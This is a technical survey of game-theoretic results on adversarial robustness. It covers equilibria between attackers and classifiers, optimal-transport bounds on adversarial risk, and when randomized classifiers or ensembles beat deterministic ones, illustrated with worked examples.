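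### A small cost of attacking removes the pure equilibrium

In the earlier example, inputs at 0 (label −1) and 1 (label +1) are equally likely, and the budget is 0.5. In one of its pure equilibria, the attacker moves both inputs to 0.5, and the defender predicts −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upward. The attacker has to move the −1 input to get it misclassified, but gains nothing by moving the +1 input, because the defender classifies it correctly wherever the attacker can put it. If the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering inputs, it leaves the +1 input alone. Then only the −1 input arrives at 0.5, so the defender should predict −1 there. The attacker responds by moving the +1 input instead, and the players keep changing strategies, as in matching pennies.

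Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Their defender chooses a binary classifier that outputs the sign of a continuous function, and their attacker chooses a deterministic rule φ. The payoff is

$$R(h,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where R is the error rate under attack and Ω is one of two penalties. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker alters, which stands for a limited number of queries or a wish to avoid detection. The norm penalty is the average distance that the attacker moves an input. The budget ε is below 1, so under either penalty a successful alteration is always worth more than it costs.

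To see what the penalties do, suppose the two classes are equally likely and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1. The defender predicts +1 above 0 and −1 below, and without an attack the error rate is 15.9%. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.5. If there is no penalty for altering inputs, it can shift every input by 0.5 toward the other class. The classes are then centred at −0.5 and +0.5, the error rate is 30.9%, and 0 is still the best boundary. This is a pure equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues call it trivial, because the attacker moves even inputs that are already misclassified or too far from the boundary to cross it. Its classifier is still the most robust one possible, as in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

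With the mass penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs that the defender classifies correctly and that lie within 0.5 of the boundary, and it moves them just across. The stretch from 0 to 0.5 then contains only −1 inputs, made up of those the attacker moved there and the 9.2% of the class that started there. The defender's best response gives each place the label that is more likely there after the attack, so the defender swaps the labels between −0.5 and 0.5. This cuts the error rate from 30.9% to 6.7%. But the new classifier has three boundaries, and the attacker's best response to it raises the error rate to 50%.

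With the norm penalty, the attacker alters the same inputs but moves each one only to the boundary, where inputs of either class count as errors. The stretch beside the boundary again contains only inputs of the wrong class, so the defender again gains by relabelling it. The general proof uses the same observation. A best attack moves all inputs of the class the defender predicts out of a strip on one side of the boundary. The few inputs that remain there belong to the other class, so the current label is wrong for them.

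This proof needs inputs of both classes to occur everywhere, because otherwise the strip might be empty after the attack. That is a strong assumption for images of clearly different objects. Meunier and colleagues note that if the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest input that can occur makes no errors under attack. A penalized attacker then does nothing, and the game has a pure equilibrium. The proof also needs the classifier to have a boundary, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. If +1 is the more likely label at every point, a defender who always predicts +1 and an attacker who never alters anything are in a pure equilibrium.

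The lack of an equilibrium also matters little when the penalty is small. If the game without the mass penalty has a pure equilibrium, adding the penalty gives the defender no reason to change, and the attacker can gain at most λ by avoiding needless alterations. In the two-point example with λ = 0.1, a defender who commits first to a deterministic classifier holds the payoff to 0.45, and an attacker who commits first secures 0.40, a difference of 0.05.

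Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any classifier with a boundary, some other classifier does better against the strongest attack on the first. They conclude that no deterministic classifier is optimal against every attack. This doesn't rule out a deterministic classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, since the best choice for a player who moves first need not be part of an equilibrium. They also infer that the duality gap is always positive, but this needs a further argument, because a game with no duality gap can still lack an equilibrium if a player can approach the best result but never reach it.

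### Randomizing closes the gap

The two-point game with λ = 0.1 has a mixed equilibrium. The defender labels any input at 0.5 by a fair coin toss, and the attacker moves both inputs there. Each alteration succeeds half the time and gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, so the attacker has no reason to stop. The defender sees equal numbers of both labels at 0.5 and can't do better than the coin toss.

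Pinot and colleagues left open whether a mixed equilibrium always exists, partly because distributions over attack rules are hard to describe mathematically. Meunier and colleagues avoided such distributions by letting the attacker directly choose Q, the distribution of altered, labelled inputs. They could do this because the payoff depends only on where the altered inputs end up. The attacker may split the probability at each original input among several points, as long as each point is within distance ε of the input and keeps its label. The possible choices of Q form a ball around the original distribution in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the longest move needed to turn one into the other. The more common Wasserstein distances average the moves, so an attacker could move a few inputs very far.

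If the defender draws a classifier θ from a distribution μ, the payoff is

$$R(\mu,Q)=\int\!\!\int L(\theta,x',y)\,dQ(x',y)\,d\mu(\theta).$$

This is linear in each player's distribution. An attacker who uses Q₁ with probability t and Q₂ otherwise gets

$$R\big(\mu,\,tQ_1+(1-t)Q_2\big)=t\,R(\mu,Q_1)+(1-t)\,R(\mu,Q_2),$$

and the same holds for a defender who mixes two distributions of classifiers. Randomizing gives the attacker no advantage against a known μ, so the maximum over Q is still the ordinary adversarial risk.

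The remaining steps concern only the attacker. The ball is convex because choosing at random between two allowed attacks is itself an allowed attack. It is also compact when closed balls of inputs are compact, as they are for images, because a sequence of allowed attacks can't lose probability at infinity. The payoff also can't drop at the limit of such a sequence. For the error loss, this is because a score of exactly zero counts as an error, so if misclassified inputs approach a point on the boundary, that point is misclassified too.

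A minimax theorem of Ky Fan needs compactness and this one-sided continuity for only one player. The other player's set just has to be convex, and distributions over classifiers always form a convex set. The theorem therefore gives

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}R(\mu,Q)=\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}R(\mu,Q),$$

so the duality gap is zero. The same argument works for the game with the mass or norm penalty. The cheapest way to turn the original distribution into Q has a cost that is convex in Q, so subtracting it leaves the payoff concave for the attacker, which is all that Fan's theorem requires. A game can thus have no pure equilibrium and no gap once the players randomize.

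The equation has a maximum for the attacker because the attacker's set is compact, so an optimal Q always exists. It has only an infimum for the defender, who may be able to approach the best value without reaching it. Suppose the data consist of one input at 1 with label +1, the attacker can move it by 0.5, and the classifier's score is wx. With the bounded loss 1/(1 + exp(margin)), the attacker moves the input to 0.5 and the loss is 1/(1 + exp(w/2)). This is 0.27 at w = 2 and 0.007 at w = 10, and it falls toward 0 as w grows but never reaches it. In such cases, an approximate equilibrium still exists for any positive tolerance. An exact one exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss can't jump up at a limit of parameters, or if the defender mixes over a finite list of classifiers.

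The theorem covers any bounded loss that meets the continuity condition, including the error. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the theorem covers it only if the scores are bounded. When the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex, Meunier and colleagues show that the gap is zero even without randomization. This result applies to linear classifiers with logistic loss and bounded weights and inputs, but not to deep networks.

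Finding the equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Even attacking an equal mixture of linear classifiers is NP-hard in general, because it is equivalent to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a data set. Meunier and colleagues therefore assume access to an attack that gets each classifier's loss right to within δ. For a fixed list of n classifiers with losses between 0 and M, they repeatedly compute the attack and shift probability toward the classifiers that it hurts least. After T rounds, the best mixture so far is within

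$$2\delta+2M\sqrt{n/T}$$

of the optimum. With four classifiers, the error loss and exact attacks, 1,600 rounds guarantee an excess of at most 0.1.

### Binary classifiers without restrictions

Whether the defender needs to randomize depends on which classifiers are available. In an example from Meunier and colleagues, half the data sit at 0 with label −1, a quarter at −1 with label +1 and a quarter at 1 with label +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that predicts +1 only below −1/2 and one that predicts +1 only above 1/2. The attacker can make either one misclassify every input. If the defender chooses between them with a fair coin toss, the adversarial risk falls to 3/4. The attacker reaches this risk by moving both +1 groups to 0 and splitting the −1 group evenly between −1 and 1. These strategies form an equilibrium, since neither player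 can gain by changing only their own.

But if the defender could also choose the classifier that always predicts +1, the adversarial risk would be only 1/2. No classifier does better, because the attacker can move all the +1 inputs to 0, where the two labels are then equally common. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium once this classifier is added, although without it an equilibrium requires randomization.

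The game generally has an equilibrium when the defender can use any binary classifier and the attacker incurs no penalty for changes within the budget. For example, suppose there are +1 inputs at 0 and 3 and −1 inputs at 1.5 and 8, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. Two inputs with opposite labels can meet if they are at most 2 apart, so the input at 1.5 can meet either the one at 0 or the one at 3. The attacker moves the inputs at 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. The defender accepts an error on the input at 1.5 and predicts +1 below 5.5 and −1 above. This classifier gets one input in four wrong under any attack, which is the error rate the attacker can force.

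For larger data sets, the attacker looks for as many separate meeting pairs as possible, because the defender makes one error on each pair. The defender gives up as few inputs as it can so that no two remaining inputs with opposite labels can meet. It can then label every altered version of the remaining inputs correctly. Every meeting pair joins a +1 input to a −1 input, so a graph theorem proved by Dénes Kőnig in 1931 applies, and the largest number of separate pairs equals the smallest number of inputs the defender must give up. Every finite data set with two labels therefore has a pure equilibrium.

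Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog proved the version for continuous data in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021). They used optimal transport, the mathematics of the cheapest way to match one distribution with another. The attacker changes the two class distributions, each weighted by how common the class is, so that they overlap as much as possible:

$$\min_{h}\;R_\varepsilon(h)\;=\;\max_{P_0',\,P_1'}\;\int\min(p_0',p_1').$$

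The left side is the lowest adversarial risk of any binary classifier. The right side is the largest overlap the attacker can create by moving each input by at most ε, where p₀′ and p₁′ are the densities after the attack. In the example with two normal distributions, shifting both curves by 0.5 creates the largest overlap, 30.9%. Pydi and Jog showed that if the original data have densities, both players have optimal strategies that don't randomize. This doesn't contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, whose game penalizes the attacker for altering inputs.

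It isn't obvious that an optimal robust classifier exists. In ordinary classification, the defender can pick the more likely label separately at each point, but this doesn't work under attack because the label at one point affects every input within distance ε. The adversarial risk is also harder to define, because in two or more dimensions, the altered versions of some well-behaved sets of inputs form sets that standard measure theory can't handle without an extension. In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2021), Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri showed that, under suitable assumptions, some classifier attains the lowest adversarial risk.

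There may be several such classifiers, and they can differ in ways that matter to users. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an example on a line where 10% of the data have label −1 and are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. The other 90% have label +1 and are spread evenly on both sides, out to −1 and 1. With a budget of 1/8, always predicting +1 is optimal and has an adversarial risk of 10%. The defender can also predict −1 between −1/8 and 1/8 without raising this risk, because the attacker can't move any +1 input into that interval and can still move every −1 input out of it. This second classifier gets 5% of the unaltered data wrong, compared with 10% for the first.

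Frank treats such classifiers as equivalent because every classifier between them is also optimal. She proves that, for data with densities, the optimum is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs at points where both labels are equally likely. In one dimension, she also shows that if the densities are continuous and a region labelled +1 begins at $a$, then $p_1(a+\varepsilon)=p_0(a-\varepsilon)$. The two sides are the densities at the farthest points from which an attack can push an input across the boundary, so moving the boundary slightly would add as many errors as it removes.

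Training minimizes a surrogate loss rather than the error. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that the gap is also zero for losses that never increase with the margin, approach zero as the margin goes to infinity, and satisfy a mild continuity condition. These include the logistic and exponential losses. The loss doesn't have to be convex or bounded, and the data don't need densities, but the defender must be able to choose any score at each point, including infinite ones. Infinite scores are necessary because a larger score is always better where only one label occurs, which is also why the weight in the earlier example kept growing.

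Both players then have optimal strategies, and any optimal attack is a best response to any optimal classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this helps explain transfer attacks, in which inputs altered to fool one network also fool another. An optimal attack depends on the data, not on a particular network, and one such attack is optimal for all of these losses at once. The explanation is plausible but indirect, because networks in practice may be far from the optimum, attackers don't use the optimal attack, and their paper left computing it as an open problem. Their theorem also doesn't show whether a low surrogate risk implies a low error rate under attack.

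### More than two classes

With three or more classes, an unrestricted defender may need to randomize even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs with different labels, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. The corners of an equilateral triangle with sides slightly shorter than 2ε are an example, if the attacker can move each input a Euclidean distance of up to ε. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of the three inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A defender who picks at random between the two possible labels at each meeting point achieves 1/2. The attacker can hold the accuracy to 1/2 by sending each input to each of its two meeting points half the time. Kőnig's theorem doesn't apply because the possible pairs form a triangle and no longer join two groups.

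The shape of the threat set also matters. Under an l-infinity budget the threat sets are boxes, and if every pair of these boxes overlaps, they all share a point. The attacker could then move all three inputs to that point and limit even a randomized defender to an accuracy of 1/3.

Nicolás García Trillos, Matt Jacobs and Jakwang Kim worked out the general case in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2023). Their defender assigns a probability to each label, and the loss is the probability of drawing a wrong one. Once the attacker has moved the inputs, the defender's best response gets the most common class right at each place. The attacker therefore wants to minimize the total size of these largest classes. For a fixed budget, the highest possible robust accuracy is

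$$\min\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \tilde\mu_i\le\lambda\ \text{for every class } i\Big\},$$

where $\tilde\mu_i$ is the distribution of class i after the attack, weighted by its frequency, and λ is any distribution of mass that is at least as large as every class everywhere. In the triangle, λ needs a mass of 1/6 at each of the three meeting places, for a total of 1/2. Their model also allows costs that depend on the distance moved, and the cost then enters the formula as an extra term. In a later paper, the three authors proved that an optimal probabilistic classifier exists.

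These results give a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every model, including neural networks of any size. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the bounds to convex losses such as cross-entropy. In the triangle, the best output at each meeting place gives both labels probability 1/2, so the cross-entropy can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. The older result implied a lower bound of only 0.50, because cross-entropy is never smaller than the probability of error.

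For a finite data set, their bound is the solution of a convex problem with finitely many variables. The problem has constraints for every group of classes that could meet, and the number of constraints quickly becomes too large. Keeping only the constraints for small groups makes the problem easier and still gives a valid bound, though perhaps a weaker one. For a hard distance limit, they assume, without proving it, that the formula for the optimal classifier gives a function that can be integrated.

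Since real data are only a sample, it also matters whether a slight change in the data can greatly change the optimal strategies. Under a hard limit, it can. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes three classes that the attacker can barely bring together at a single point. If one class moves away by an arbitrarily small distance, the attacker can no longer bring it together with either of the other two, but can still bring those two together. If the classes are equally likely, the best possible robust accuracy jumps from 1/3 to 2/3.

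Kim and Kwon prove that, under their conditions, optimal classifiers and attacks computed from a sample converge to those for the population as the sample grows. The proof relies on a cost that changes smoothly enough with distance, so it does not cover a hard limit on distance. They also show that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes, and that the optimal classifier is unique for two classes. Their uniqueness argument for two classes assumes that the data have densities and that each class's possible inputs form a connected region.

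### An equilibrium between a one-step attack and random noise

Most of these theorems let the defender choose from a very large set of classifiers. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Ambar Pal and René Vidal instead fix a binary classifier and let the defender only add a perturbation to the input after the attacker has added one. They prove that if the decision boundary is flat near each input, the fast gradient method (a single full step along the gradient) as the attack and randomized smoothing (adding random noise to the input) as the defense form a Nash equilibrium.

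Because the boundary is flat, the direction straight toward it is the same whatever noise the defender draws, and only movement in that direction helps an input cross. A full step in that direction is therefore a best response to any noise. In the equilibrium, the attacker takes this step and the defender uses noise that does best against it. That noise depends on the data distribution, and Pal and Vidal show how to approximate it from a finite sample.

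The result doesn't show that one-step attacks suffice against real networks. If the boundary curves within the attacker's reach, the best direction can change along the way, and a multi-step attack can find errors that a single step misses. The result also doesn't compare smoothing with retraining the classifier, because the defender in this game can't retrain it.

### How the theorems fit together

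Pinot and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about pure equilibria from Pydi and Jog because only Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for needless alterations. Randomization becomes useful when there is such a penalty, when the defender has a limited choice of classifiers, or when there are more than two classes. The table lists the assumptions, with "free" meaning that the attacker faces no penalty for alterations within the budget.

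| Theorem | Defender's classifiers | Attacker | Loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Deterministic, binary, with a boundary; both classes occur everywhere | Deterministic, pays for alterations | Error | No pure equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | Random draws from any family | Free, may randomize | Bounded, including error | No gap; the defender may only approach the optimum |
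| Meunier and colleagues, convex case | Deterministic, from a convex family | Free, may randomize | Bounded and convex in the parameters | No gap |
| Pydi and Jog | Any deterministic binary classifier; data with densities | Free | Error | Pure equilibrium |
| Awasthi, Frank and Mohri | Any deterministic binary classifier | Free | Error | An optimal robust classifier exists |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | Any binary score function, including infinite scores | Free, may randomize | Surrogate that never rises with the margin | No gap; both players have optimal strategies |
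| García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim | Any assignment of probabilities to two or more labels | Free within a budget, or pays by distance | Probability of error | Exact value of the game; optimal strategies exist |
| García Trillos and García Trillos | Same | Same | Convex, including cross-entropy | Exact lower bound on adversarial risk |
| Pal and Vidal | One fixed binary classifier with a locally flat boundary, plus added noise | Free, adds a perturbation | Error | One-step attack and randomized smoothing are in equilibrium |

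## When does a randomized classifier beat every deterministic one?

A deterministic classifier is a randomized one that puts all its probability on a single label for each input, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out. So allowing randomization can't raise the lowest achievable adversarial risk. When the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs, whether randomization lowers the risk depends on the number of labels and on which deterministic classifiers the defender could use instead.

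### Thresholding a mixture

In the earlier three-point example from Meunier and colleagues, half the data sit at 0 with label −1 and the rest at −1 and 1 with label +1. Suppose one classifier answers +1 only below −1/2 and another only above 1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 1 on its own, and mixing them lowers the risk to 3/4, but a constant classifier has a lower risk still, 1/2.

The defender can build such a constant classifier from the mixture, which answers +1 with probability 1/2 outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 and with probability 0 inside it. The defender picks a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the new deterministic classifier answers +1 wherever this probability exceeds α. If α is below 1/2, the classifier answers +1 on both sides of the interval, and the attacker can cause an error on every input, so the risk is 1. If α is 1/2 or more, the classifier never answers +1,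 and the risk is 1/2. Each case covers half the thresholds, so the average risk over all thresholds is 3/4, the same as the mixture's.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that this works for every randomized classifier with two labels. Write h(x) for the probability that it answers +1 at x, and $h^\alpha$ for the deterministic classifier that answers +1 where h(x) > α. Then

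$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

The formula can be proved one input at a time. Suppose an input has label −1 and the attacker can raise the probability of +1 to at most 0.7. The randomized classifier then errs with probability 0.7, and the thresholded classifier errs if α is below 0.7, which covers 70% of the thresholds. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers the probability instead, say to 0.4 at the lowest. The randomized classifier then errs with probability 0.6, and the thresholded one errs if α is at least 0.4, which covers 60% of the thresholds. Averaging over the data gives the formula. Since the average risk of the thresholded classifiers equals the randomized classifier's risk, at least one threshold gives a risk that is no higher.

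Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the general result as an inequality, with equality if h is continuous or takes finitely many values. The argument above gives equality in every case, because whether the attacker can reach the extreme probability or only approach it matters at just one threshold.

Pinot and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better, even with two labels. The results are compatible because their attacker is penalized for altering inputs, so the averaging argument no longer holds. In the earlier two-point game with a penalty of 0.1, the coin toss at the meeting point limits the attacker to 0.40, while either classifier obtained by thresholding it allows 0.45. The coin toss is better for the defender because the attacker is also penalized for attacks that fail.

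### Votes, noise and the limits of a model class

A randomized ensemble draws one of M models at random to answer each query. Thresholding it at α means adding up the probabilities of the models that predict +1 and answering +1 if the total exceeds α, which is a weighted vote. So for every randomized ensemble with two labels, some deterministic weighted vote among the same models is at least as robust. There are at most $2^M$ different votes, and only M if the models are equally likely to be drawn.

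The best voting rule is not always the majority vote. Suppose there are three equally likely models, and for each input the attacker can fool two of them with the same alteration but can't fool the third at all. Suppose also that the two labels are equally common and that each pair of models is the vulnerable one on a third of the inputs with each label. Each model then has an adversarial risk of 2/3, as does the randomized ensemble. The majority vote fails on every input, so its risk is 1. Answering +1 when at least one model does protects all the +1 inputs and none of the −1 inputs, for a risk of 1/2. Requiring all three models to agree on +1 protects only the −1 inputs, so its risk is also 1/2. The risks of these three voting rules average 2/3, as the theorem requires.

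Averaging the models' outputs carries a similar risk. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) prove that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, but they also construct two linear classifiers in the plane whose average is less robust than either. A defender can therefore safely replace a randomized ensemble with a deterministic one only after checking which threshold works.

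Noise injection adds random noise to the input or to the model's weights before each answer. If the noise goes into the input, thresholding at 1/2 gives the usual form of randomized smoothing. Despite its name, this is a deterministic classifier that returns the most likely label under the noise. The theorem implies that smoothing with some threshold, not necessarily 1/2, is at least as robust as injecting the noise. The exact probabilities rarely have a formula, so in practice a program estimates them from many noisy copies of the input, which leaves some randomness.

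The thresholded classifier may also lie outside the defender's original model class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in the plane with linear classifiers and a Euclidean budget of 1. Half the data are at (0, 1) with label +1. The rest have label −1 and are split evenly among (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). A linear classifier that protects the +1 input can protect only one of the three −1 inputs, so no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. Two mirror-image classifiers each have a risk of 1/3, and their even mixture has a risk of 1/4.

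Thresholding this mixture gives two classifiers. One predicts +1 where either linear model does, and its adversarial risk is 1/2. The other predicts +1 only where both do, which is a wedge that opens upward from about (0, −0.95). The wedge's tip is 1.05 away from the input at (0, −2), just beyond the attacker's reach, and the attacker can't cause an error on the other three inputs either, so this classifier's adversarial risk is 0. The mixture therefore beats every linear classifier, but a defender who can combine two lines doesn't need to randomize.

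The same paper shows that no randomized ensemble has a lower risk than the best (or nearly best) single classifier if the regions that the available binary classifiers label +1 are closed under union and intersection. This is because the region that a weighted vote with positive weights labels +1 can be built from unions and intersections of the individual classifiers' regions. For example, a vote that needs two of three models to agree labels a point +1 if it lies in the first and second regions, the first and third, or the second and third. Classifiers that answer +1 above some cutoff on a single feature meet the condition, but linear classifiers in the plane don't.

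Neural networks of a fixed size needn't meet this condition either, but a network M times as large can run M models side by side and count their votes. A fair comparison should therefore include computation, since the vote runs all M models on every query while the randomized ensemble runs only one. The theorem also guarantees only that a good threshold exists for a given mixture, and training a mixture of small models may be easier or harder than training one large robust model.

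### The matching penny gap

Whether a mixture beats the models it draws from depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. For a given input, let V be the probability that the defender draws a model the attacker could fool if it knew the draw. Let S be the attacker's highest probability of fooling the drawn model with a single alteration chosen without knowing the draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call V − S the matching penny gap. If the attacker can fool either of two models but not both with one alteration, it has to guess which one the defender drew, as in matching pennies.

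Averaged over the data, V is the average adversarial risk of the models, because it allows a separate attack on each. The average of S is the mixture's adversarial risk, because an attacker who can't see the draw has to settle on one alteration. For a mixture μ, therefore,

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[V-S\big].$$

The mixture beats every model in its base class exactly when the expected gap exceeds the average risk of the mixed models minus the lowest risk in the class. If two equally likely models have risks of 40% and 50%, and 40% is the lowest in the class, the expected gap must exceed 5 percentage points.

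In the three-point example, the attacker can fool either model at the input 0, but fooling one requires a move to the left and fooling the other requires a move to the right, so V = 1 and S = 1/2. For the inputs at −1 and 1, a move to 0 fools both models, so there is no gap. The expected gap is 1/4, which lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4. The randomized classifier therefore beats every deterministic one when the class contains only these two models. If the class also contains the constant classifier, the best deterministic risk is 1/2, and the gap would have to exceed 1/2 for the randomized classifier to beat it.

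The gap can be as large as 1. Suppose there is one input, and every available linear classifier labels it correctly but has a boundary that just touches the Euclidean ball of allowed alterations. Each classifier has exactly one point where the attacker can fool it, so each has a risk of 1. If the defender draws the direction of the boundary uniformly at random, any particular alteration fools the drawn classifier with probability 0, and the mixture's risk is 0. The gap is always 0 when the classifiers have nested regions and parallel boundaries, such as circles of different sizes around the same centre, because an alteration that crosses the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one.

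This gives developers of ensembles a reason to train models that fail at different points, provided that the models are about equally robust. The gap is difficult to measure with many models, because this requires finding the largest set of them that fail at a common point.

Suppose two deterministic classifiers both have the lowest adversarial risk that any binary classifier can achieve. Then on almost every input where the attacker can fool each of them, it can fool both with the same alteration. Otherwise the expected gap between them would be positive, and their mixture would have a lower risk than either. Thresholding the mixture would then give a deterministic classifier that also beats them both, which is impossible.

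### Conflicts among three or more classes

With three or more labels, a single probability is not enough to describe the randomized classifier, and the threshold theorem does not hold. The triangle example from the previous section is a counterexample because randomizing there raises the best robust accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' randomized classifier for the triangle draws one of six deterministic classifiers with equal probability. Each ranks the three labels in a different order and gives every point the highest-ranked label among the inputs that can be altered to reach it. For each input, the attacker can fool any of the four classifiers that don't rank that input's label first, but a single alteration fools only three of the six. Randomizing therefore lowers the risk by 1/6, from 4/6 = 2/3 to 3/6 = 1/2.

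Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, worked out when a randomized classifier beats every deterministic one on a finite data set. They define the randomization gap as the lowest adversarial risk of any deterministic classifier minus the lowest risk of any randomized one. They compute it using the conflict hypergraph, which comes from earlier work by Dai and colleagues. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges, called hyperedges, can join any number of points. In the conflict hypergraph, the points are the inputs in the data set, and a hyperedge joins a group of inputs if they all have different labels and the attacker can move them all to the same place.

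Let $w_i$ be the share of the data at input i, and let $q_i$ be the probability with which the classifier gives input i its correct label under the worst alteration. The highest possible robust accuracy is the solution of

$$\max_q\ \sum_i w_i q_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e .$$

For deterministic classifiers, each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, which makes this the integer packing problem. The defender picks the set of inputs with the largest total weight in which no two inputs with different labels can be perturbed to the same point. For randomized classifiers, $q_i$ can be any number from 0 to 1, which makes it the fractional packing problem. The randomization gap is the difference between the optimal values of the two problems.

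The constraint is necessary because the inputs in a hyperedge can all reach the same point with different labels, and the label probabilities there can't add up to more than 1. It is also sufficient. Given values $q_i$ that meet all the constraints, the defender can set each label's probability at a point x to the largest $q_i$ among the inputs that have that label and can reach x. The inputs with these largest values, one per label, form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the defender can assign any remaining probability to any label.

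### The pentagon and its relatives

Suppose five equally common inputs, each with a different label, sit at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.55. The attacker can move two neighbouring inputs to the same point because they are 1 apart, but can't do this with other pairs, which are about 1.62 apart.

A deterministic classifier can't protect both of two neighbouring inputs, so it can protect at most two of the pentagon's five corners. Its best robust accuracy is therefore 2/5, and its lowest risk is 3/5. A randomized classifier can protect every input with probability 1/2 by tossing a fair coin between the two possible labels wherever neighbours can meet. This is optimal because the protection probabilities $q_i$ at the two ends of each side must sum to at most 1. Adding the five constraints counts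 every input twice, so the five probabilities sum to at most 5/2, an average of 1/2. The lowest randomized risk is therefore 1/2, and the randomization gap is 1/10.

The table compares several arrangements of equally common inputs, each with its own label. Randomizing doesn't help on the square, because a deterministic classifier can already reach a robust accuracy of 1/2 by protecting two opposite corners.

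| Arrangement | Best deterministic accuracy | Best randomized accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle: any two can meet, but not all three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Square: only neighbours can meet | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pentagon: only neighbours can meet | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Heptagon: only neighbours can meet | 3/7 | 1/2 | 1/14 |
| Heptagon reversed: all groups without neighbours can meet | 2/7 | 1/3 | 1/21 |
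| Ten inputs: any two can meet, but no three | 1/10 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a positive gap requires at least one of three structures:

- a group of inputs in which every two can meet but which can't all meet in one place, like the triangle;
- an odd hole, which is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of inputs in which only neighbours can meet, like the pentagon;
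- an odd anti-hole, which is the reverse, a ring of this kind in which every pair can meet except neighbours.

The proof uses the theory of perfect graphs, which are the graphs without odd holes or odd anti-holes. With two labels, every conflict is between a −1 input and a +1 input, so labels alternate around any cycle, its length is even, and no three inputs can all conflict with each other. This rules out odd holes, odd anti-holes, and sets of inputs whose perturbation regions overlap in pairs but share no common point, which gives another proof that the gap is zero for two labels. Under an l-infinity budget, the regions are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs share a common point. The last structure therefore can't occur, but odd holes and anti-holes can.

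The structures are necessary but not sufficient for randomization to help, because the frequencies of the inputs also matter. If one corner of the triangle holds 60% of the data and the others 20% each, the best strategy is to protect the large one, and randomizing adds nothing. But whenever one of the structures is present, some choice of frequencies produces a positive gap. A computer can check for the structures in polynomial time. Deciding whether the gap is at least a given size is co-NP-complete, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that no quick test can determine whether the gap is positive unless P = NP.

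### How much randomization can gain

The last row of the table belongs to a family of examples with K classes and one input per class. The inputs are at the points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on in K dimensions, and the attacker can move each by a Euclidean distance of up to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. This is just enough to move any two inputs to their midpoint, but not to bring three together. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, while a randomized one can protect each with probability 1/2, so the gap is 1/2 − 1/K, which approaches 1/2 as K grows.

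This example depends on the budget. Once the attacker can move inputs about 0.816, three of them can meet, and the best randomized accuracy falls to 1/3. The example is impossible under an l-infinity budget, so Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give a construction based on odd holes that works under both l-infinity and Euclidean budgets. It starts from graphs in which no three points are all connected, yet every large set of points contains a connected pair. Each step joins six copies of the previous graph and reduces the guaranteed shortfall below 1/2 by a third. The example allows several inputs to share a label.

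The best randomized classifier's accuracy under attack can exceed the best deterministic one's by at most 1/2. No two inputs that the randomized classifier gets right with probability above 1/2 under every alteration can conflict, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1. A deterministic classifier that always gives the randomized classifier's most likely label therefore gets all of these inputs right under every alteration. The remaining inputs add at most half their share of the data to the randomized classifier's accuracy, so the deterministic classifier loses at most that much.

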